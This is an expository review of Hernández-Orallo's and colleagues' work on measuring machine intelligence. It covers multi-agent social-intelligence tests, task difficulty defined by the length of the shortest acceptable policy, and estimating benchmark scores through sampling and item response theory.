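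Expecting people to win is a reasonable check on a test, but it becomes a poor guide if testers keep changing the tasks until people do. Hernández-Orallo raises this concern about IQ tests for machines, which testers might revise each time a program passed them. A change to the class of environments therefore needs a reason beyond its effect on the results. One such reason was the importance of social life to human intelligence, and *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) adds other agents of varying intelligence to the environments.

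## Drawing opponents and partners for tests of social intelligence

In the tests described so far, the subject is nearly always alone. Legg and Hutter's class includes environments with other intelligent agents, because a program can simulate them, but such programs are so long that they get almost no weight. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) argue in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* that using a universal distribution might be like evaluating agents for Mars. They cite research which found that chimpanzees and human children deal about equally well with space, quantities and causes, but that the children are better at dealing with others. A test without other agents therefore leaves out much of what sets people apart from apes, and perhaps from Q-learning in the anytime prototype.

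Adding other agents to a test by hand makes the test circular. A game's difficulty depends on who else is playing, so the tester has to know the other players' intelligence before measuring the subject's.

### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried to break the circle by building up the population in rounds:

1. Draw an environment with room for m agents, and m agents to fill it, all from universal distributions.
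2. Let the agents act, and keep track of each one's average reward R, which lies between −1 and 1.
3. After each step, remove each agent with probability δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where δ and ε are small constants, and put a new agent in its place.
4. With a small probability, replace the environment too, but keep the agents.

The **Darwin-Wallace distribution** of degree i consists of the agents likely to be present after i steps, together with a newly drawn environment. Changing the environment favours agents that adapt over those that specialise. Despite the name, the process has no reproduction, inheritance or mutation.

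Suppose δ is 0.1 and ε is 0. An agent that averages 0.5 has a 2.5 per cent chance of removal at each step, and one that averages −0.5 has a 7.5 per cent chance. After 50 steps, 28 per cent of the better agents remain, but only 2 per cent of the worse ones.

The 2011 paper allows new agents to come from either the original universal distribution or the current one, and the choice matters a great deal. With the original distribution, the better agent gains only a factor of three over the worse one in the long run, because it stays three times as long. That hardly helps if its program is 100 bits longer, since it then starts at a disadvantage of 2^100. With the current distribution, its advantage compounds by about 5 per cent per step, and it overcomes that disadvantage after roughly 1,400 steps. In their 2012 restatement, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe the rounds as generations and draw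 new agents from the previous generation's distribution, so good agents can eventually dominate.

This works only in theory. A simulation has a limited number of agents, and without mutation a complex agent has to be drawn complete. A particular 100-bit program comes up about once in 10^30 draws. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution is uncomputable, and intractable even with computable substitutes for K. They also note that some reference machine should give approximately the same weights, but that finding it would be much like defining the distribution.

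The practical recommendation is to run a series of tests. Existing programs take the first test in simple environments, the best of them become "certified" and populate the next test, and the process repeats. A very capable agent may do badly in an early test, where the other agents are too simple for its abilities to matter, so the tester may have to bring it back later.

In *Extended subdomains*, Alexander objects that random programs are almost never intelligent, and that a procedure that often produced intelligent ones would be nearly as hard to build as artificial general intelligence. This objection is strong against random drawing but weaker against the ladder, which can use existing programs and improves as they do.

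### What happened when agents shared an environment

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested how much the presence of other agents changes scores, and reported the experiment in the 2012 paper and a shorter version, *On Measuring Social Intelligence*. They let several agents move about at once in the anYnt project's nine-cell environments with Good and Evil. Agents in the same cell split the reward. The learners were Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning, a variant that also estimates the value of each situation. The experimenters had tuned all three for environments without rivals, and ran each arrangement in 100 environments.

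| Agents present | Steps | Average reward of the learners |
|---|---|---|
| One learner alone | 10,000 | Approaching 0.5 |
| Three learners and a random agent, competing | 10,000 | Below 0.02 |
| Three learners, competing | 100,000 | Near 0.2 for Q-learning and SARSA, about 0.1 for QV-learning |
| Two Q-learners against two SARSA agents | 100,000 | In each team, about 0.13 for one member and near 0 for the other |

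The scores drop partly because the agents divide a limited supply of reward. The three competing learners together collect about 0.5, as much as one learner alone. Sharing cannot explain the scores below 0.02, however, because almost no agent was collecting any reward.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blame the learners' poor results on the number of situations they have to tell apart. Counting positions alone, a nine-cell environment has 648 arrangements. Adding two agents raises this to as many as 52,000, and adding a third raises it to 472,000. A learner can meet at most about 2 per cent of those 472,000 in 10,000 steps. A trial with two further agents supports this explanation. One of them moved to Good's cell whenever it was in a neighbouring cell, and it earned a good share of the rewards, while the learners did no better than the random agent.

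In the cooperative setting, where all agents received the group's average reward, three learners and a random agent did even worse than in competition, because the reward no longer indicated whether a learner's own move had earned it. Without the random agent, the learners eventually did slightly better than when competing.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the Darwin-Wallace distribution might become demanding after a single generation, because even unintelligent agents make an environment much harder. But a random agent has no intentions for a learner to infer, so the learner sees only noise. The experiment therefore shows that adding other agents makes a task harder, not that it makes the task social. They also guessed that people would cope with such environments and the learners would fail, which would finally distinguish people from the learners, but they did not test any people.

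### Separate weights for agents, environments and roles

In 2014 Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, defined social intelligence as expected performance among other agents. They count only results, so a generous or outgoing agent that earns little reward is not socially intelligent in this sense. Their task has three parts: an environment μ, the role i that the subject plays in it, and the line-up l of agents in the other roles. Each part has its own weight:

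Ψ(π) = Σ p(μ) · p(i, μ) · p(l) · R(π, μ, i, l), summed over every environment, role and line-up.

R is the subject's expected average reward. Roles can belong to teams, whose members always receive the same reward. A line-up's weight is the product of its members' weights. This weight is the same in every environment because Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo want agents that can play many games rather than a specialist for each.

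The definition does not specify which agents to include. Adding strong agents makes the test harder when they are opponents and easier when they are teammates.

### Whether the score corrects for the sampling

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define a test as a finite sample of episodes, with its own distributions for drawing agents, environments, roles and numbers of steps. They warn against confusing these distributions with the weights, which represent how relevant a case is to the ability being measured. A case of little relevance may still be worth drawing often if it is representative or gives robust results. They also define the probabilities over whole samples instead of single episodes, so that a tester can require variety or a range of difficulties.

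Writing x for a combination of environment, role and line-up, and p(x) for the product of its weights, their score is

score = Σ p(x) · R(π, x) / Σ p(x), with both sums over the episodes drawn.

The formula multiplies each result by its weight p but, unlike importance weighting, does not divide by its sampling probability q. A combination drawn twice as often therefore counts twice as much. With repeated draws, the score approaches an aggregate whose weights are proportional to p × q.

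Suppose a subject beats an ordinary opponent with probability 0.9 and an expert with probability 0.1. If the ordinary opponent has a weight of 0.9 and the expert has a weight of 0.1, the subject's aggregate score is 0.82.

| Share of episodes against the ordinary opponent and the expert | Weights the score really uses | Score in a long test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 90% and 10% | 0.82 |
| 90% and 10% | 99% and 1% | 0.89 |
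| 10% and 90% | 50% and 50% | 0.50 |

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's formula gives the right answer only when all sampling probabilities are equal. They suggest that setting these probabilities equal to the weights may speed up convergence to the true value, but doing so squares the weights in their formula. An infinite class cannot have equal sampling probabilities, so the formula is wrong there for every sampling distribution q.

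The exception is an episode in which nothing depends on chance. The test never repeats such an episode, and a sample that covered the entire class would give the exact aggregate, but no tester will cover all of a large class.

*Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2015) repeats the formula unchanged. Both papers define a test's error as the mean squared difference between the score and the true aggregate, which combines systematic bias with random variation. This error would reveal the problem if the true aggregate were known. Both papers attribute bias to the sampling procedure or the number of steps, but the simplest repair is to divide each weight by q(x).

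### What makes an environment social

Two agents in separate mazes are not in a social situation, even if each receives the average of both rewards, because neither can affect what the other does. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore ask whether changing the line-up of other agents changes how a subject acts (action dependency) and what reward it can expect (reward dependency).

Other properties concern the use of social skill. An environment rewards competitive anticipation if a subject can do better against a patterned opponent than against a random one, and cooperative anticipation if two teammates gain more together than when paired with random agents. A good test should also discriminate between subjects and rank them consistently, which is impossible if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The remaining requirements are mostly practical, and include bounded rewards, interchangeable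 roles, reliable scores and a reasonable testing time. The most important property is validity, meaning that the test measures all of social intelligence and nothing else, but it can't be expressed as a formula.

They applied this list to five games. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. The winner gains a point and the loser loses one. In their version of predator-prey, three predators have six moves to catch one prey on a four-by-four grid with obstacles. The ranges below cover all possible choices of subjects and other agents.

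| Property | Matching pennies | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of rewards between roles | −1 | 0 |
| Benefit from anticipating opponents | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1 to 0.5 |
| Benefit from anticipating teammates | No teammates | −1 to 1 |
| Consistent ranking, with ties allowed | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Consistent ranking, without ties | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Interchangeable roles | No | No |

The correlation of 0 in predator-prey is an average over three pairs of teammates, who always get the same result, and three pairs of enemies, who always get opposite results. The teams also explain the ranking figures, because teammates always tie, and a tie counts as consistent when ties are allowed and as a failure when they are not. The higher minimum for predator-prey is therefore partly due to the scoring rule.

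Matching pennies needs only a few dozen rounds, but against a random opponent every subject has an expected score of 0. It also involves no cooperation, and a program built only for this game may beat people. Predator-prey requires both competition and cooperation, but once predators coordinate well enough to always catch the prey, better players get the same result. A single chase is also unreliable, because a small change in the first moves can reverse the outcome, though chases are short enough to repeat many times.

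Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo judged none of the five games valid as a test of social intelligence. The prisoner's dilemma was too narrow, Pac-Man had a ceiling like that of predator-prey, and robot football also tested skills such as predicting the movement of a ball. In all five, a bad choice of other agents could reduce action and reward dependency to zero. For example, if all the available opponents behave identically, swapping one for another has no effect on actions or rewards. The analysis of Pac-Man and robot football rests on informal estimates. The ranges show what is possible in each game rather than the values for a particular test with a fixed population.

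### Copies of the subject as opponents

To choose the population, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo return to the idea of a distribution that keeps shifting towards agents with better results. Alexander proposes avoiding the choice by having the environment run copies of the subject. In one example, the subject plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy that trains twice after every move. The environment needs only 10 or 20 lines of code, because the subject supplies the opponent's intelligence. A copy that trains differently can develop different habits from the subject, so playing it may differ from playing oneself.

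The method works for programs whose code the tester has, but Alexander concedes that it is virtually impossible to use with people. It also gives every subject different opponents, which makes scores hard to compare. An agent that never learns and one that learns everything the first time both gain nothing from double training, so both can tie with their copies and receive the same score.

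## Weighting tasks by the length of their solutions

A game's difficulty can depend on the other players, but Hernández-Orallo argued in 2014 that the length of a task's description is a poor guide to its difficulty even when the subject acts alone. This problem was not apparent in the C-test, because the program that generates a letter series is also its solution, so the description and the solution have the same length.

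In interactive tasks, the shortest program for an environment can be much longer than the shortest good solution. Suppose an environment simulates the weather of a continent, which takes a very long program, but gives the full reward whenever the agent presses the left button. The shortest good solution is "always press left". The solution cannot be much longer than the environment's program, because a policy can contain a copy of that program and a routine that tries out actions on the copy.

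Hernández-Orallo disputes the view, often repeated by researchers, that Legg and Hutter's Υ generalises the C-test to environments that respond to the subject. Υ is based on the complexity of the task, whereas difficulty in the C-test depended on the complexity of the solution. In *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013), he had already begun to describe environments by the complexity of the policies that do well in them.

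### Splitting the aggregate by difficulty

Suppose some rule gives every task a difficulty h. The weight of a task is then the total weight of its difficulty level, w(h), times the task's share of that level, p(μ|h). Grouping the terms of the aggregate by level gives

Ψ(π) = Σ w(h) · Ψ_h(π), summed over the difficulties h,

where

Ψ_h(π) = Σ p(μ|h) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over the tasks of difficulty h.

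Ψ_h is the agent's average result at one difficulty level, which is one point on its response curve. Any aggregate can be written this way, whatever rule is used for difficulty, so the formula adds no assumptions. It separates two choices that Υ combines: how much each difficulty counts and which tasks represent it. In the C-test, the exponent e set how much each difficulty counted.

The choice of w can reverse a ranking. Suppose two new agents are tested on a class with ten levels. Agent A solves every task at levels 1 to 5 and none at levels 6 to 10, while agent B solves 60 per cent of the tasks at every level.

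| Weight of level h | Share of levels 1 to 5 | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all levels | 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Proportional to 2^(−h) | 97% | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Proportional to h | 27% | 0.27 | 0.60 |

A's score is the share of the weight on the first five levels, so A scores higher whenever that share is above 60 per cent. A drop in weight of about 8 per cent from each level to the next is enough, so the weights don't have to halve. Further testing could not settle which agent is better, because the example already gives both response curves exactly.

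Hernández-Orallo would give hard levels at least as much weight as easy ones. With equal weights, an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 2h scores twice as high as one that solves everything up to h, which is a reasonable property for a scale. Equal weights cannot add up to 1 over infinitely many levels, but the score is still finite if the agent's curve eventually falls to zero and stays there.

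### The shortest acceptable policy

Hernández-Orallo considered several ways to derive difficulty from agents' results. The average result of a random agent gives only a baseline. An average over all programs, weighted by 2^(−K), mostly reflects the few shortest ones. Dividing each policy's length by its result and taking the lowest ratio favours short policies that do badly. In one example, a 1-bit policy with a result of 0.42 beats a 2-bit policy with a result of 0.78, because their ratios are 2.38 and 2.56 bits per unit of reward. Using the length of the best possible policy is too strict, because a very good agent that makes one small mistake no longer qualifies.

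The solution was a pass mark. A policy is acceptable if its expected result on the task is at least 1 − ε, where the tester chooses the tolerance ε. The difficulty of a task is the length L, in bits, of its shortest acceptable policy:

h(μ) = min { L(π) : E[R(π, μ)] ≥ 1 − ε }.

The pass mark applies to the average, so an acceptable policy may fail badly now and then.

*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) shows how much the tolerance matters. Researchers have asked dolphins, sea lions, elephants and many other animals to choose between two quantities. In Hernández-Orallo's version, the subject sees two panels of up to 16 dots each and must pick the one with fewer. A short program can do this without counting. It places random points on each panel and picks the one where fewer points land on a dot. It is right about 87 per cent of the time with 100 points per panel, about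 75 per cent with 10, and 57.5 per cent with one.

Many animal studies treat 80 per cent as success. At that pass mark, the difficulty of the task is at most the length of the point-throwing program. The program can choose the wrong panel because the dots vary in size, and a few large dots can cover more of a panel than many small ones. A pass mark close to 100 per cent would therefore rule the program out and probably make the task harder. At 50 per cent, a program that always chooses left would pass.

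Hernández-Orallo considers the value of ε unimportant, because rescaling a task's results can turn any pass mark into any other, and 0.5 could serve for every task. But choosing the rescaling still requires deciding what counts as solving each task, such as whether 80 per cent is enough on the dot task.

The definition deals well with the "heavens" and "hells" that make up so much of Υ. Heavens have the lowest difficulty because any policy is acceptable in them. Hells have no acceptable policy, and Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *General Intelligence*, gives such unsolvable tasks infinite difficulty. A tester can leave out both extremes and spend the available time on the levels in between. Raising h guarantees longer solutions, whereas raising the complexity of the environments in the anytime test did not guarantee harder tasks.

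### A finite score without weights

Defining a task's difficulty as the length of its shortest acceptable policy makes it possible to weight all difficulty levels equally, because each agent's total score stays finite. Suppose an agent's result on a task counts as 1 if the agent is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. If an agent of length L solves a task, it is itself an acceptable policy, so the task's difficulty is at most L. The agent therefore solves nothing above difficulty L, and its response curve is zero there. The curve never rises above 1, so if the levels start at 1, the area under it, Σ Ψ_h(π), is at most L, or 80 for an 80-bit agent.

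The proof depends on the pass mark because, with raw results, an agent that earned 0.1 on every task, however hard, would have an infinite area under its curve.

Hernández-Orallo also gives a version that takes account of every acceptable policy, since a task with many solutions is easier to solve by searching:

h(μ) = −½ · log Σ 2^(−2L(π)), summed over the acceptable policies π.

Logarithms here are to base 2. If the only solution is 40 bits long, the difficulty is 40, as before. If all other policies of 40 bits or more also work, the difficulty can fall to about 20. The bound still holds, because an acceptable agent of length L contributes at least 2^(−2L) to the sum.

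The bound has little practical value for real systems, since the program of a large neural network is billions of bits long. Hernández-Orallo proposes stopping at a difficulty of about 200, because searching through 2^200 policies (more than 10^60) is hopeless without prior knowledge. But people and trained systems have prior knowledge, and a test that stopped at 200 would cover only what an agent could work out from scratch. It would exclude translating from English to Spanish, one of Hernández-Orallo's own example tasks, because a good translator needs a vocabulary that takes far more than 200 bits to write down.

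The number of attempts also matters. A program that tries every policy in turn and keeps the one that works best has a fixed length. If it has unlimited attempts and each starts afresh, it will eventually solve every solvable task, and its early failures won't affect its long-run average score. No solvable task is then harder than the length of this program, so solution length stops being a useful measure of difficulty.

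An agent with only one attempt at a task cannot learn from earlier attempts. Suppose the task is to recite a long text that never changes, and the tester shows the text after each attempt. An agent with several attempts can use the short policy "repeat what you saw last time", but an agent with one attempt needs a policy that already contains the text. Hernández-Orallo suggests allowing a finite number of attempts greater than one, which the tester must also choose.

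### What running time breaks

Length alone also misjudges tasks that are simple to describe but laborious to solve. The rules of Go are short. A short program could therefore play perfectly by examining every possible continuation of the game, although it would never finish in practice. By length alone, Go is an easy task. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty*, instead defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find the simplest acceptable policy. As with Levin's Kt in the C-test, the basic formula adds running time to length:

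h(μ) = min [ L(π) + log S(π, μ) ], taken over the acceptable policies π,

where S is the expected number of steps that π takes on the task.

The proof no longer works with this formula because the agent's length, L, is the same for every task, but the number of steps it takes, S, can vary. If a 100-bit agent solves one task in 2^50 steps, that task's difficulty is at most 150. If it solves another in 2^900 steps, that task's difficulty is at most 1,000. If the number of steps is unlimited, there may be no difficulty above which the agent always fails, and the area under its curve can be infinite.

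The tester can go back to weights, for example by letting w fall slowly or by testing only a finite range of levels. Limiting the number of steps also restores the bound. If the agent may take at most T steps, it solves nothing above level L + log T, so a 100-bit agent limited to 2^40 steps solves nothing above level 140. A tester can't count the steps in a dolphin's thinking, but a time limit has the same effect on any subject that thinks at a finite speed.

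When chance affects the results, a searcher also has to repeat a policy to find out whether it is good enough. *Stochastic Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) includes this checking in the effort. The number of repetitions grows with the variance of the results and shrinks with the square of their distance from the pass mark. In the paper's invented examples, a 10-bit policy takes 200 steps per attempt and the pass mark is 0.5. If the policy always earns 1, confirming it takes four attempts, and the difficulty is 10 + log₂(4 × 200), or 19.6. If it always earns 0.51, confirming it takes 93 attempts and the difficulty rises to 24.2.

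### Three ways to draw a task

Once the tester has chosen a measure of difficulty, there remains the question of which tasks to use at each level. Equal weights, as in the C-test, are impossible at a level with infinitely many tasks. Hernández-Orallo compares three schemes:

| Scheme | What the tester draws, in order |
|---|---|
| Direct | A task, with weight 2^(−K(μ)) |
| By difficulty | A level, all levels equal; then a task of that difficulty, in proportion to 2^(−K(μ)) |
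| By solution | A level, all levels equal; then a policy of that length, all policies equal; then a task which that policy solves, in proportion to 2^(−K(μ)) |

Hernández-Orallo rejects completing the solution scheme by favouring tasks that are easy to describe once the policy is known, because doing so would again tie the description of the task to its solution and distort the meaning of difficulty.

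The 2014 note derives the solution scheme by rewriting the formula for the difficulty scheme, and incorrectly sets the two formulas equal. A task that the solution scheme draws at level 20, for a 20-bit policy, may also have a 10-bit solution, which makes its difficulty 10.

To see the difference, suppose a class has three tasks and there are only two policies, X, which is 10 bits long, and Y, which is 20. Only X solves task 1, only Y solves task 2, and both solve task 3, which therefore has difficulty 10. Task 1's program is one bit shorter than the other two, so task 1 gets twice the weight of any other task in the same pool.

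| Scheme | Weight of task 1 | Weight of task 2 | Weight of task 3 | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By difficulty | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| By solution | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The solution scheme can draw task 3 at both levels. This takes weight away from the only hard task and puts X ahead of Y.

The problem is worse in a full class. Every policy solves a heaven, so the solution scheme can draw heavens at every level with at least some fixed minimum probability. Even the shortest agent's curve then never falls to zero, and without weights the area under it is infinite. The proof of boundedness applies to the difficulty scheme, not the solution scheme.

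The tester could repair this by discarding any task that has a solution shorter than the drawn policy, and any policy left with no tasks. That restores the bound, but the schemes still weight tasks differently. If one policy solves most of the simply described tasks at some level, the difficulty scheme gives those tasks most of the level's weight, while the solution scheme gives that policy no more weight than any other. The repair also takes a lot of computation, since the tester has to show that no shorter solution exists.

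In 2015 Hernández-Orallo saw the solution scheme mainly as a convenient way to build tests, because a tester could generate tasks and agents, record which agents solve which tasks, and work out the weights afterwards. For other purposes, the 2014 note favoured the difficulty scheme as simpler and more natural.

### Policy-general intelligence

The solution scheme later became the basis of a definition of general intelligence. Hernández-Orallo's 2016 conference paper *Is Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns (SLODR) Meaningful for Artificial Agents?* distinguishes task-general intelligence, which is success across many different tasks, from **policy-general intelligence**, which is success on tasks that need many different solutions. A thousand tasks that look varied can all have the same solution, and weighting policies equally prevents such a group from dominating the score.

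In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) compares this with an old dispute in psychology. An IQ score depends on the mix of tasks in the test. The g factor is a statistical estimate of whatever makes people who do well on some mental tests tend to do well on others, and it depends less on the mix. Υ resembles an IQ score in that it is determined by the distribution of tasks.

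A policy-general score differs from g because it needs no population. Psychologists derive g from correlations within a population, and a different population can give a different result. The score also depends on the tester's decision to give every policy of the same length equal weight, while the correlations behind g are an empirical finding.

The 2016 paper looked for such correlations among very simple programs. Each task was a ring of 21 cells containing 0s and 1s, which changed at every step according to one of 256 rules. The agent occupied one cell, saw its two neighbours, and could move or change the cell it was on. It earned more reward when more 1s were nearby. Hernández-Orallo wrote agents in a language with six instructions, which kept programs short enough for him to estimate the length of the shortest acceptable policy for each rule.

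Among 400 random programs, results on different rules had an average correlation of 0.146. But all the tasks rewarded the same thing, so a program that happened to surround itself with 1s did well under many rules. When the experimenter let programs see their rewards and reversed the rewards half the time, the average correlation among 256 programs fell to 0.004. The correlation was slightly higher when the most capable programs faced the hardest rules, but the 2019 paper found no clear support for a general trend.

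The experiment shows that a tester can estimate solution-based difficulty in a tiny world. It also shows how easily difficulty can become dependent on the test population again. The pass mark for each rule was the result that separated the best 10 per cent of programs from the rest, so a different set of programs could have changed the difficulties.

*Diversity Unites Intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) splits general intelligence into two numbers. Capability is the area under the response curve. Generality is high when an agent solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and little beyond it. In the ten-level example, A has a capability of 5 and B has 6, but A is more general, even though B solves some tasks at every level. An agent with limited resources cannot solve everything, so B's successes on hard tasks matter less here than its failures on easy ones. *General intelligence disentangled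 via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) develops both measures for single agents, without reference to a population. In an earlier trial in which 496 people solved mazes, those with higher capability also tended to be more general.

### Mixing tasks and splitting them

If solutions define difficulty, they can also show how tasks are related. Hernández-Orallo combines two tasks by tossing a biased coin before each attempt to decide which one the agent gets. The first task "covers" the second if solving this mixture without error is no harder than solving the first task alone. For example, adding numbers other than zero covers adding zero to a number, because anyone with a general method for addition can do both, so removing the zeros from an addition test doesn't make it easier.

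The distance between two tasks is twice the difficulty of an even mixture of them, minus the difficulties of the two tasks. For tasks of difficulty 30 and 40, the distance is 90 − 70 = 20 if one policy of 45 bits handles both. If the tasks have nothing in common and the mixture needs 70 bits, the distance is 140 − 70 = 70. Two identical tasks have a distance of 0. These comparisons require a strict pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.6, an agent that earns 0.8 on the easy half of the mixture and 0.4 on the hard half is acceptable, although it has hardly learned the hard half.

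Splitting has a limit, because a single question has no useful difficulty of its own. If a task consists only of the question 6/3, or only of 1252/626, the shortest solution is "answer 2". Likewise, if the C-test series a, d, g, j is a task by itself, its solution is "answer m". Naming one of 26 letters takes fewer than 5 bits, so every series in the test would have about the same difficulty. The new definition reproduces the C-test's difficulties only if the policy has to generate the whole series instead of just the next letter.

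Hernández-Orallo measures a question's difficulty relative to the task it belongs to. The tester finds the simplest policy for the whole task at each tolerance for error, from lenient to strict. A question's difficulty is the complexity of the simplest of these policies that answers it correctly. At a lenient tolerance, the simplest policy may handle only the most basic kinds of series. It continues a, a, a, a, a, a, a correctly but fails on a, a, c, a, e, a, g, which is therefore harder. A question is difficult in this sense when its solution has little in common with the solutions to the others. Some questions have no difficulty value because none of these policies answers them correctly.

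The larger hope is to find tasks that cover many others. Such tasks would give a theoretical basis for treating a test of arithmetic or induction as a test of an ability. Hernández-Orallo leaves open whether they exist and whether any task is useful for all the others.

### Shortest policies, small shares and the reference machine

The main practical obstacle is finding the shortest acceptable policy, which Hernández-Orallo calls the most difficult part of estimating difficulty. A known acceptable policy gives only an upper limit on that length. If a shorter one is found later, the task moves to a lower level, and the scores of agents that have already taken the test may change. If only length counts, no algorithm can find the shortest policy in every case, just as none can compute K. If running time also counts, a search is possible, but there are about a trillion candidates at 40 bits.

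The choice of tasks within a level is also unsettled. Both new schemes still weight tasks by 2^(−K(μ)), which favours those with short descriptions. Hernández-Orallo sees this as an advantage at high difficulties, where trivial tasks are excluded and the weighting favours hard games with few rules. But a handful of tasks may have most of the weight at each level, much as a few environments can dominate Υ.

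The solution scheme also still depends on the reference machine. Hernández-Orallo describes it as less subjective than Υ because changing the language for policies shifts their lengths by at most a constant. Under the difficulty scheme with equal weights, this constant is harmless for some agents. Suppose it is 20 bits, and an agent solves every task up to difficulty 100 and none above. In the other language, the agent still solves everything up to 80 and nothing above 120, so its score stays between 80 and 120. In Υ, a 20-bit shift in the length of an environment's description could change its weight by a factor of about a million.

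If an agent solves only some of the tasks at each level, however, its score depends on the machine that measures K(μ), even if the language for policies stays the same, because that machine determines each task's share of the weight at its level. Over any finite range of levels, a tester can choose a machine that puts nearly all the weight at each level on a task the agent solves, or on one it fails.

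## Estimating a benchmark score from a few of its items

Most benchmarks for language models avoid the hardest problems of a universal test because the task class is a finite list of questions, usually weighted equally, and the aggregate is the percentage answered correctly. The remaining problem is computing time. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) gives the example of a model with 176 billion parameters that took 4,200 hours of processor time to complete HELM, a large collection of language tests. A developer who wants to test every new version of a model has to run some of the questions and estimate the score on the rest.

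### Choosing the questions

In 2014, Hernández-Orallo compared several ways to estimate a benchmark score from a few of its items. One is to run the n tasks with the greatest weight, but developers can predict which tasks those will be, and the method gives no way to choose when all questions have equal weight. Another is to draw tasks at random, but the sample may include near-duplicates and questions that a strong model is certain to answer correctly.

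Sampling for diversity avoids testing near-duplicates. If two tasks are very similar, the tester can use just one and give its result the combined weight of both. Hernández-Orallo illustrates this with a collection of exercises that falls into five clusters of different sizes. The tester draws ten exercises from each cluster, so a result from a cluster of 110 must count 5.5 times as much as one from a cluster of 20. This is stratified sampling, with the clusters as strata. It helps only if exercises that look similar to the tester also give similar results.

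Sampling by difficulty concentrates on questions that the model might either solve or fail. In another of Hernández-Orallo's illustrations, the tester draws 30 of 100 exercises, all from the middle of the difficulty range. Exercises outside that range can never be drawn, so the tester has to assume that the model would solve most of the easier ones and fail most of the harder ones. Hernández-Orallo considers it too strong to assume that every system does worse on every harder task, and suggests comparing average results at difficulties that are far enough apart.

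All of these methods work better if developers do not know the questions. Hernández-Orallo recommends publishing the scoring rule and some example problems but keeping the task class and its weights secret. The test problems should preferably stay secret after the test too, so that testers can reuse them to compare systems from different years. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) notes that public benchmarks make evaluation more transparent, but that their questions can end up in a model's training data. Random sampling does not help then, because the model may have seen every question.

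If the weights are secret, outsiders also can't tell what the score is an average of. A tester could reduce this problem by publishing how the questions were written and weighted, and withholding only the questions.

### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, uses a model's results on some questions to predict its results on others. It describes the test-taker by an ability θ and each question, or item, by three numbers. The probability of a correct answer is

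P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The guessing parameter c is the probability of a correct answer when ability is very low, such as 0.25 for a blind guess among four options. The difficulty b is the ability at which the probability is halfway between c and 1. The discrimination a determines how steeply the probability rises around that point.

Hernández-Orallo plots an item with a = 1.5, b = 3 and c = 0.1. Test-takers of ability 2, 3 and 4 answer it correctly 26, 55 and 84 per cent of the time, respectively. The item is good at separating these three abilities but useless for separating abilities of −1 and 0, because the success rates for both are close to the 10 per cent floor.

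*Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from real benchmarks. A medical question about anorexia nervosa has a high guessing parameter because common sense is enough to recognise the condition. A reading question with plausible wrong answers discriminates well between models of similar ability. Another reading question has negative discrimination, so better models are more likely to get it wrong. It asks why demand for rentals decreased, and the official answer is that demand for higher-quality housing increased. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the negative discrimination to an annotation error, so the method can also help testers find bad questions.

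### A short adaptive test

An adaptive test uses these numbers to choose each question based on the earlier answers. Suppose a tester thinks a model's ability is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Every question has a discrimination of 1.5 and cannot be answered correctly by guessing. The tester always asks a question whose difficulty is close to the current estimate of the model's ability, because the result of such a question is the most uncertain.

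The first question has difficulty 0, and the model answers it correctly. A model with ability 2 would do so 95 per cent of the time, but one with ability −2 only 5 per cent of the time, so the tester now considers 2 about twenty times as likely as −2. The tester updates the probabilities of the other possible abilities in the same way and takes the average ability, weighted by probability, as the new estimate.

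| Question | Difficulty | Answer | Estimated ability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | – | – | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0 | Right | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1 | Wrong | 0.40 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Right | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1 | Wrong | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Four questions leave a lot of uncertainty. Hernández-Orallo's example of an adaptive test stops when the standard error falls to 0.15. With items like these, reaching that level takes about 80 questions.

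The tester estimates the benchmark score by using the model's estimated ability to predict its result on every question in the benchmark. If the benchmark has equal numbers of questions at difficulties −1, 0, 1 and 2, a model of ability 0.6 should solve 92, 71, 35 and 11 per cent of them respectively, or 52 per cent overall. The share of correct answers on the adaptive test, 50 per cent here, cannot serve as the estimate, because the test selects questions that the model has an even chance of solving, so strong and weak models both get about half of them right. The anytime test had no such prediction step, which is why its average reward was hard to interpret.

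Two models can also answer different questions and still receive comparable ability estimates. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommends item response theory partly for this reason, since AI systems change quickly and need frequent testing.

### Difficulty for whom?

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) explains that testers usually estimate a, b and c from a table showing which systems solved which items. The values therefore depend on the systems in the table.

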